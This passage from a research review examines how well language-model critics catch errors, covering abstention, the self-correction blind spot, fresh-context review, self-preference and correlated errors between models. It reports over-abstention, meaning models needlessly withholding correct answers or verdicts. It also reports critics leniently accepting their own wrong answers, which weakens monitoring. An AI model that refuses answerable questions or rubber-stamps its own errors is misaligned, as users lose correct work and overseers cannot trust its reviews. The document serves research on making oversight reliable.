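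Claude with OpenHands and DeepSeek with a single prompt both dismissed 21 of the 31 false alarms, but Claude wrongly dismissed only two real flaws, while DeepSeek dismissed 11. Claude was therefore better at telling real flaws from false alarms, and a different threshold can't explain the gap. The sample is small and one researcher labelled nearly all of the alerts, so differences of one or two alerts mean little.

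Xiong and Zhang measured how often real flaws are dismissed along with false alarms on a much larger scale, using the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small test programs with known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent was the best set-up at removing false alarms. It cut the share of harmless programs flagged by scanners from 98.3% to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it reviewed, or 22%.

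The losses depended on the type of flaw. The agent dismissed 1.1% of SQL injection flaws, where an attacker can slip commands into a database query, but 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it sometimes treated weak encryption and hashing as poor practice that no one could exploit. Weak encryption also accounted for many of the false alarms that the agent failed to dismiss. Changing the agent's threshold would not solve the problem, because it made both kinds of error on weak encryption.

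Access to more evidence can reduce the errors. On 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, Claude with a single prompt dismissed 8 of 22 false alarms and 1 of 28 real flaws. With SWE-agent, which let it search the rest of the code, it dismissed 21 of the false alarms and again one real flaw.

SWE-agent made DeepSeek worse on the OWASP programs. In 145 cases, DeepSeek correctly dismissed a false alarm when given a single prompt but called it real when working as an agent. It had drifted from checking the alert to looking for any weakness, such as a missing cookie setting.

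### Withholding an answer

A critic can also replace a correct answer with "I don't know" or "not enough information". The user loses the correct answer, but this misleads them less than a wrong answer would.

In *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 49.8% of MATH problems correctly. When a prompt let it say "I don't know", it withheld 28.5% of its answers and got 54.1% of the rest right, but its accuracy over all the problems fell to 38.7%. If the other answers stayed the same, about 39% of the withheld ones would have been right, compared with about half if it had withheld answers at random. The model was therefore only slightly better than chance at withholding wrong answers.

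The researchers then trained the model to write a draft, judge it, and either answer or say "I don't know". They rewarded the model for judging the draft correctly and penalised it for judging it incorrectly. They rewarded "I don't know" only if all 16 of the model's attempts at a problem had failed, and penalised it if any had succeeded. The trained model withheld 16.5% of its answers on MATH and got 50.9% of all the problems right, slightly more than before. The model can therefore learn to withhold answers without lowering its overall accuracy.

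Larger models don't always withhold fewer verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 claims along with evidence that professional fact-checkers had collected. Only 45 of the claims lacked enough evidence for a verdict. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters answered "not enough information" 93 times and judged 186 claims correctly. A related model with 27 billion parameters gave that answer 151 times and judged only 156 correctly. It withheld 58 more verdicts than the smaller model but correctly identified only five more of the claims that lacked evidence. When it gave a verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

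The researchers also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, using the 9B model in every role. Two roles propose findings backed by quotations, and an auditor assesses each quotation without seeing which side it is meant to support. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, or withholds it if no finding survives. The Tribunal withheld its verdict on 132 claims, including 63 that the same model had judged correctly on its own.

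That figure overstates the loss because the researchers scored a withheld verdict as "not enough information", which was the correct verdict on some of the 63. By their other counts, withholding lost between 35 and 37 correct verdicts. When they kept the single model's verdict wherever the Tribunal withheld one, the number of correct verdicts rose from 186 to 195. A reviewer's failure to reach a verdict is therefore a poor reason to discard the original one.

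A rule can also block an answer that the model would have given. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates cases in which the judge withholds a verdict from those in which a validation rule overrides the judge. The user sees the same result either way, but rewording the judge's prompt may not help if the rule is responsible.

Giving a model the option to abstain can make it abstain even when the question has a definite answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three models on true/false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as an option cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the question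 at least 94.6% of the time.

Without the extra option, the models answered about 66% of the skipped questions correctly. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could answer them, but guessing would score 50%, so a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also get about 66%. Accuracy on all the questions was about 79%, so the skipped ones were harder than average. The models were therefore somewhat selective, but they skipped too much. On multiple-choice questions, the extra option had little effect.

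Letting models withhold an answer doesn't always cause needless refusals. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (Yin, 2026) found no confirmed case in 300 responses to answerable tasks, although some of the prompts told the models to say when information was insufficient. But there were only three answerable tasks, and each asked for an evaluation of a report with a well-known kind of flaw, such as survey bias.

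### What pushes a critic either way

In principle, a critic's threshold should depend on the cost of each error. If a false rejection costs R and a false acceptance costs A, rejecting an answer is worthwhile only when

P(wrong) > R / (R + A)

If rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the critic should reject any answer that is more likely wrong than right. If a false rejection is nine times as bad, the critic should reject only when it is more than 90% sure the answer is wrong. Penalizing false rejections should therefore make a critic more lenient.

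Stating the penalty in the prompt may not achieve this. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), twelve versions of small open models answered factual questions under a stated scoring rule that set how confident they had to be to answer. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have made them withhold more answers, but the rate of withholding fell by 0.8 percentage points. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20% to 91%. The study tested first answers rather than reviews, and Moon notes that larger models in earlier work did respond to the stated rule. For small models, at least, the wording of the options matters much more than the stated penalty. Penalties during training may work better, as they did for the model in *REIN*.

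Critics are more likely to reject an answer when they are asked to look for faults, as in the code reviews that asked for a fix. Without that request, models tend to accept answers, as reasoning models do when they check their own work unprompted. A model that keeps writing without checking accepts its answer by default.

An instruction to report only what is certain can make a critic more lenient or stricter, depending on what the critic reports. A code reviewer following it will leave out doubtful objections, so it will pass more code, both faulty and correct. A fact-checker following it will endorse fewer claims, including true ones. In the study by Liu, Rao and colleagues, the demand for support on every point likewise reduced endorsements.

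## Whether a fresh context is enough

Rewording a critic's instructions mostly moves its threshold. Changing what the critic sees might also improve its judgement. A common proposal is to have the same model review the answer in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system of agents that runs research projects, works this way. Its critic gets the hypothesis, the plan, the results and the criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. This is meant to prevent anchoring, or relying too heavily on earlier decisions. On one project, auditors confirmed five problems in the system's work and 11 to 27 in rival systems' work. But the systems differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the fresh context helped.

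A new session removes three possible problems at once. The original conversation contains the reasoning behind the answer, and a critic that reads it may follow it to the same conclusion. The answer also appears in the model's own turn, which may lead the model to treat it as settled. Finally, the conversation may be so long that the model loses track of details.

The remedy would depend on the cause. If the reasoning causes the problem, hiding it should help, although the answer itself could still sway the critic. If the label causes it, moving the same text into the user's message should be enough. If length causes it, a short summary of the conversation should work about as well as removing the conversation entirely.

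### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the label by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the error was in the model's own turn, and the model carried on writing from there. In the other, the same words were in the user's message, and the model replied in a new turn. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

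A value of 0 means the placement made no difference, and 1 means the model never recovered from errors in its own turn.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models actually made. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives some results for other models and for another test on tracking objects as they change places.

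| Model | Test | Right, error in user's message | Right, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial questions | 82.2% | 69.2% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K | 88.4% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GSM8K | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | Tracking objects | 99.6% | 9.6% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | GSM8K | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% |

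Claude Sonnet 4 could clearly answer the trivial questions, yet it left more than half of the errors in its own turn uncorrected, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. The last model in the table learned from the output of a reasoning model, and its blind spot on GSM8K is slightly negative. Reasoning models generally had small or negative blind spots, so the 64.5% average doesn't apply to them.

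The experiment changes more than the label, as Tsui acknowledges. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, and it can get the right answer by solving the problem without noticing the error. When the error is in its own turn, the model has just finished an answer, and nobody has asked it to check anything. In Tsui's simplest example, it writes that 1 + 1 is 3 and stops. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely models correct themselves unprompted. A model in a self-critique loop is asked to review its answer in a new turn, so its blind spot could be much smaller.

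### Why models don't correct themselves unprompted

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 70.1%, almost matching the 70.7% of its reasoning version. "Wait" may work largely because the model has to keep writing after it.

Training data may explain why models rarely write such words themselves. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in eight training datasets. In the five ordinary ones, the typical example had none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, and its average blind spot fell from 90% to 22%. Over 98% of the examples were not about maths, but the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting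 itself.

Tsui also looked for the label inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded each model's internal state at the last word of the error in both versions, then averaged the difference over many problems. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal space that separates "my turn" from "the user's turn". Pushing the state towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn, while pushing it in a random direction generally had little effect. A direction measured on GSM8K also worked on the other two sets.

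This is good evidence that the models' internal record of whose turn it is affects whether they correct an error. It isn't the only influence, because "Wait" barely moved the state in that direction. Very strong pushes could also reduce accuracy. Llama's fell from 48.6% to 27.3% on the trivial questions, and the model sometimes started a new turn as if replying to a user.

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait", the training and the steering might all simply make a model more likely to change whatever it has written.

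### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread as a model writes. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and multiply together the effects of all the later steps, which gives a matrix. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines whether applying the matrix repeatedly makes a disturbance grow or fade. Their main theorem states that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. A second theorem states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if

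κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word disturbs the model's state.

The second theorem fails where it matters, when ρ is 1 or more. The right side is then zero or negative, so any word that disturbs the state at all would cure the blind spot. The paper concedes that the threshold is "vacuous" there. It accounts for the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but under its first theorem there is no blind spot at that value. The proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

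A more basic problem with the first theorem is that its proof assumes an outside error enters as fixed text, while the model's own error enters as a disturbance to its internal state. Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text, so this difference can't explain the experiment's results.

The measurements don't support the theory either. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their text models before any correction, the same figure as Tsui's average for 14 other models. But their results for the four models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%.

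### Errors the model made itself

Planted errors can be easier for models to catch than their own. Tsui also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on errors they had made and left uncorrected, this time putting the errors in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui calls this a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

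Even those few corrections may have nothing to do with the change of label. Tsui didn't have the models answer the same questions afresh, with the error hidden, and they would probably have got some of them right on a second attempt. So for small models, at least, moving an answer out of the model's own turn leaves most of its real errors uncorrected.

An older experiment seems to show the opposite. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered no and gave the false equation 13 × 745 = 9,677 as its reason. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false in a new session, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

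The task explains much of the gap between these results and Tsui's. The models answered "yes" or "no" before reasoning, then invented a reason to match. The researchers asked about the invented claim alone in a new session, so the model had to check one simple fact instead of searching a whole solution for errors. They also tested only false claims, so the figures don't measure how often a model rejects a true one.

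A model can't necessarily correct an error that its internal state reveals. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used models' internal states to tell right reasoning from wrong with 95% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The models gave their wrong reasoning an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, close to the 4.87 they gave their right reasoning. But the researchers couldn't use the internal signal to fix the errors. By contrast, Tsui's steering worked on planted errors, in questions the models could often answer correctly.

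### Rating the same code in a new session

A better test of a fresh context has models review answers in both the original context and a fresh one, and includes right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix bugs in real software and rate whether each fix was correct. The models rated the same fix in a new session, in the turn after writing it, or in the same response as the fix. Running the software's tests showed which fixes worked.

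Given one right and one wrong fix of its own, GPT-5 rated the right one higher 99% of the time in a new session. This fell to 92% when it rated its fixes in the following turn and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Staying in the original session raised its ratings of wrong fixes more than its ratings of right ones, so the new session made GPT-5 better at telling them apart as well as changing its threshold.

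Conversation length can't account for the drop in these results, because the conversations were short. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Putting the code in the model's own turn wasn't enough to cause the drop either, because Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's fixes just as well when they appeared there. The bias was strongest when the model had written the code and also saw it in its own turn.

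That differs from Tsui's finding that models did not correct other models' errors once those errors were in their own turn. The request to review may explain the difference. A model tends to carry on from whatever is in its turn unless it is asked to review it, in which case it seems to judge other models' work fairly and to be lenient mainly towards its own.

This is the best evidence here that a new session improves judgement. But 99% is far better than most critics manage, and even agents that could run their own programs missed many of their errors. GPT-5's right and wrong fixes may have been unusually easy to tell apart. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and didn't test long working sessions. A new session also doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

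### Anchoring on the answer itself

A fresh critic still sees the answer, and a wrong answer can mislead a model wherever it appears. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compares how well models solve problems with and without a wrong draft in view. Even when the models were told the draft contained an error, seeing it lowered accuracy in 23 of 24 pairings of six models and four sets of competition problems. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 25.0% on one set, while Nemotron-32B's fell only from 83.8% to 76.9%. The tests measured how well models solve problems, not how well they judge answers, but they suggest that once a critic has rejected an answer, the model may do better to start again without it.

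This kind of anchoring can happen without the label. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models often repeated wrong answers they had seen earlier, whether the answers came from the user or from their own previous turns. The wrong answers were chosen at random from the available options, so they weren't mistakes the models were already inclined to make. Seeing an answer also made the models more confident.

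Length and earlier mistakes have separate effects on accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) kept the length of a task fixed and varied the share of earlier turns that contained errors. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose. Larger models were better at handling length, but not at handling their own past errors. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), five models that answer questions about images invented more details when their context included their earlier answers, which they tended to repeat and extend.

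Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model's own earlier replies can lower its accuracy even in short conversations. Three models received 48 maths problems piece by piece, over four to nine messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems when it could see its own replies and 43 when it could see only the user's messages. Mistral-7B solved 3 and 17 respectively, and Llama-4 Scout solved 41 and 46, though chance could explain the difference for Llama-4 Scout.

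Mistral often kept asking for more information after it had everything it needed, as if continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. Removing those replies also shortened the conversation, but length is unlikely to be the main cause because the conversation was only about six messages long.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

If seeing the answer anchors the critic, one remedy is to hide the answer too. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) did this with Llama 65B, an early open model, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model writes a draft and a list of questions that would check its facts, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then writes a final version. In their example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. One of the checking questions is where she was born. The model answers Chicago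 and removes her from the list.

The researchers compared versions in which the model could see the draft while answering its questions with versions in which it couldn't. The table shows the share of listed names that were correct on two sets of list questions, and a factual accuracy score out of 100 for short biographies.

| Version | Easier lists | Harder lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
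| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Checks with the draft in view | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 36% | 21% | – |
| Draft hidden, each question answered alone | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task in the table, but on the easier lists, most of the gain came from the check itself. Over the 56 easier questions, the drafts contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. Checking with the draft in view left 23 right and 55 wrong. Hiding the draft and answering the verification questions together left 21 right and 38 wrong, which is 17 fewer wrong names but also about two fewer right ones. Every version of the check lost about a third of the right names, so even a check that mostly helps can discard many correct answers.

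The form of the question mattered too. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of its single-fact questions correctly. On the harder lists, 19% of the names were right with yes/no questions, compared with 22% with open questions such as "Where was she born?" In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. A critic in a fresh context usually faces a yes/no question too, because it has to say whether a given answer is right.

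### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the everyday practice of pasting finished work into a new session and asking for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model reviewed the work under four conditions, with three runs of each. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that match a planted error.

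| Review | What the reviewer has | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | The full conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with prompt | The work and the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

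The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but the statistical tests used only the first run. Song later found that 92% of the problem descriptions in the third run of single self-reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the run, which raised the average for one self-review from 24.5% to 27.1%. The fresh session's lead would have been statistically significant with that run included, but wasn't without it (p = 0.26).

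Song still considers the advantage over a second self-review robust (p = 0.004). But that advantage also comes mostly from the first run. In the other two runs, the fresh session averaged 24.4%, the fresh session with the prompt 23.9%, and the second self-review 23.2%.

The fresh session and the single self-review each found about 1.4 of the five planted errors per piece. The fresh session reported fewer other problems, 3.1 compared with 4.2, which is why its F1 was slightly higher. Song counted these other problems as false alarms, but some may have been real errors.

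Other weaknesses make even the direction of the differences uncertain:

- The surviving records contain no raw model output, so nobody can check the other runs either.
- The self-reviews were in Korean and the fresh reviews in English. English may have helped the model, but the scoring software matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have cost the fresh reviews points.
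- All the reviews ran in separate processes that carried nothing over, and the paper leaves unclear how the self-reviews received the conversation.

Song also used the method on the paper itself. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session found ten more in the references, including invented co-authors. The first version still credited Tsui with figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper, and Song discovered this only by checking each citation against its source.

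### What the reviewer loses

A critic that can't see the conversation doesn't know what the user asked for in it. Suppose a user asks for an invoice with prices that exclude tax. A critic that sees only the invoice may report the missing tax as an error, which is a false rejection. If the user had asked for tax and the model forgot it, the same critic might see nothing wrong.

Missing context often changes how a model answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that giving a model only the last message of a conversation materially changed its answer in 44.7% of cases. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of real conversations matter, using GPT-5 to judge the answers. Deleting everything before the current message made the answers much worse. But replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often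 worked as well as keeping the full text.

Keeping the model's full replies in context sometimes made its later answers worse. In one conversation, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its earlier code that didn't suit the new method, but it wrote a correct program when that code was left out of the context.

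The user's messages and a short record of what has happened may therefore be worth keeping, while the model's own replies can often be left out. In a second experiment, Şenol replaced long conversations with a summary of the current facts, such as the stock left in a warehouse. Accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher than with the full history. But a separate program had worked out those facts, so the models also received correct information they might not have worked out themselves.

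Some review systems give reviewers other material in place of the missing conversation. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a system used at the company GA technologies in which all the reviewing agents start without the conversation. One type sees only the code, while others can also consult the project's written rules or outside sources.

Song's experiment is the closest test of whether a reviewer should also see the user's request. Adding the original prompt lowered the average F1 from 28.6% to 23.8%. Song suggests that any trace of how the work came about may anchor the reviewer. But the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the reviewer with the prompt did better in the third run. Most of the planted errors were also ones a reader could find without knowing the request, such as a wrong number or a contradiction, so the prompt had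 little chance to help.

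## Whether the critic must be a different model or have different evidence

A fresh context doesn't fill gaps in a model's knowledge, so the same model may well repeat its mistake in a new session. A separate critic should therefore help only as far as its errors differ from the generator's.

Suppose a generator and a critic each get 80% of four-option questions right, and the critic accepts the generator's answer only if it matches its own. In the middle row of the table, the critic also misses half of the questions the generator misses, and when both are wrong, they pick the same option 60% of the time.

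| Critic's errors | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the generator's | 64 | 1.3 | 98% |
| Partly shared | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| Identical | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A critic that makes the same errors as the generator accepts every answer, so it adds nothing. But the independent critic also rejects 16 right answers, compared with 10 for the critic that shares only some of the generator's errors.

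### Critics that repeat the generator's errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested six small open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on five sets of medical questions. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context. The prompt showed the image, the question and a "proposed answer" without saying who wrote it.

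The critics accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. They also accepted about 81% of the right ones (calculated from the study's other figures), so their verdicts did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Medical images seem to be unusually hard to check, since in a smaller comparison five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on everyday images.

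A critic could accept its own errors simply because it accepts nearly everything. To separate this general leniency from leniency toward its own errors, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, again without saying which model had written each answer. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then adjusted for how lenient each critic was overall and how convincing each generator's errors were.

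Each odds ratio is a critic's odds of accepting its own wrong answers divided by its odds of accepting other models' wrong answers. The odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it, so a ratio above 1 means that the critic accepts its own errors more readily. The last column converts each ratio into the share of its own wrong answers that a critic would accept if it accepted half of the other models' wrong answers.

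| Critic | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Own wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 90% |

All six models accept their own errors more often than other models' errors. The gap in percentage points is smaller for a critic that accepts most errors from any model. If it accepts 80% of other models' errors, the same ratios mean it accepts 90% to 97% of its own.

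### Favouritism or the same mistake

A model reviewing its own answer might accept an error because it is biased toward its own writing, or because it repeats the mistake that produced the error. Rewriting the answer in another style could remove the bias, but only new knowledge or evidence can correct the mistake.

Jin and colleagues tested whether critics favour their own answers, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. The critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The researchers conclude that the preference is stronger for errors, but the 7.1-point difference falls to 3.3 points when Gemma-4 is excluded. Replacing a self-critic with another model would therefore catch more errors but would probably also reject more right answers.

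Another of their tests points to false belief. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. By a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%) became right. Seeing the old answer therefore can't have caused most of these repeated errors.

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, has the same ambiguity. Earlier studies had a judge choose between its own answer and another model's, and counted how often it chose its own when it was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four of these studies with a control, replacing the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, favouritism toward its own answers couldn't explain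 the choice.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. On MMLU, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 51% of the time. The gap was larger for some bigger models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' 43% of the time.

Most apparent self-preference is therefore poor judgement on questions the judge can't answer. A judge that chooses other models' wrong answers almost as often as its own will not catch many more errors when another model wrote them, so using a separate model as the critic gains little by itself.

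*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a different control. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give that answer. This keeps a model from looking biased just because it writes well, but a model that mistakes its wrong answer for a correct one will still look biased.

### Errors that survive repeated review

False acceptance does more harm when a loop feeds the critic's verdict back to the model. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which the model received the verdict and an explanation, then answered again. For 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, the final answer was still wrong and the critic accepted it. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

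Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The critic may not have caused the whole drop, because the prompt for the next attempt requested "a corrected answer" regardless of the verdict. Like other leading requests, this could have pushed the model to abandon correct answers.

### A test that could prove the answer wrong

The same researchers designed a remedy called MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout but changes its task. The critic no longer asks whether an answer looks right. It looks for one visible fact that would prove the answer wrong. Suppose the model has said that a shadow on a chest X-ray is in the left lung, and the critic has accepted this. MirageCheck then takes three steps, with separate model calls in fresh contexts:

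1. Contrast. The model answers the original question again without seeing the first answer. Suppose it now says the right lung. Another call sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as which side of the image the shadow is on.
2. Measure. A new call sees the image and this neutral question, but neither answer. It records what it observes.
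3. Bind. A final call sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, with no sign of which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. The critic's acceptance stands only if that is the original answer.

The second answer therefore determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote. MirageCheck doesn't change rejections, so it can only make the critic stricter.

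The method cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 44.8%. That share was 14.6 points lower than with the best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. The paper's tables are inconsistent about the size of the effect, and another average over the same tests shows a fall from 72.9% to 39.5%.

In the first set of figures, false rejections also rose, from about 19% to 36%. Assuming bell-shaped scores, the critics' discrimination improved only from about 59% to 64% on the earlier scale, where 50% is guessing. Raising the threshold alone until the critic rejected just as many right answers would have cut false acceptances to about 51%. Most of the drop in false acceptances therefore came from greater strictness, and a smaller part came from better judgement.

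Jin and colleagues tested whether greater strictness alone explained MirageCheck's results by cancelling acceptances at random, which gave worse results than MirageCheck. This was a weak test, because a stricter critic would cancel its most doubtful acceptances first. MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per answer, so they checked whether the extra calls explained the result. A majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck, but fewer than half of the cases in that test had a usable verdict from every method.

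In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. It prevented the loss but produced no gain.

These results count against the claim that a critic must be a different model, because the same model judged answers somewhat better when the task changed. They don't show that a second model would be worse, since the study never compared MirageCheck with a critic from another model on both right and wrong answers. The method also depends on the second answer differing from the first, so it has no disagreement to test when a model makes the same mistake every time.

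### How different other models are

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model's errors may not be independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

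Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about two points to the agreement rate, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than five. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

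Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

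Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. One wrong option often looks more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would tend to choose it. Benchmarks also contain some wrong answer keys. On those questions, accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong, which would make them in particular seem to share errors. The two studies therefore probably overstate how often strong models share real errors, though neither measures by how much.

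A judge's similarity to the model it is judging also affects its verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and a weaker link remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

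### Critics from the same family and from other families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared three kinds of critic directly: the generator itself, a relative from the same model family, and a model from another family. They covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. To measure a critic's value, they used what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − generator's accuracy

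The gain from drawing new answers until the critic accepts one, assuming no limit on the number of draws, was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often the critic accepted wrong answers.

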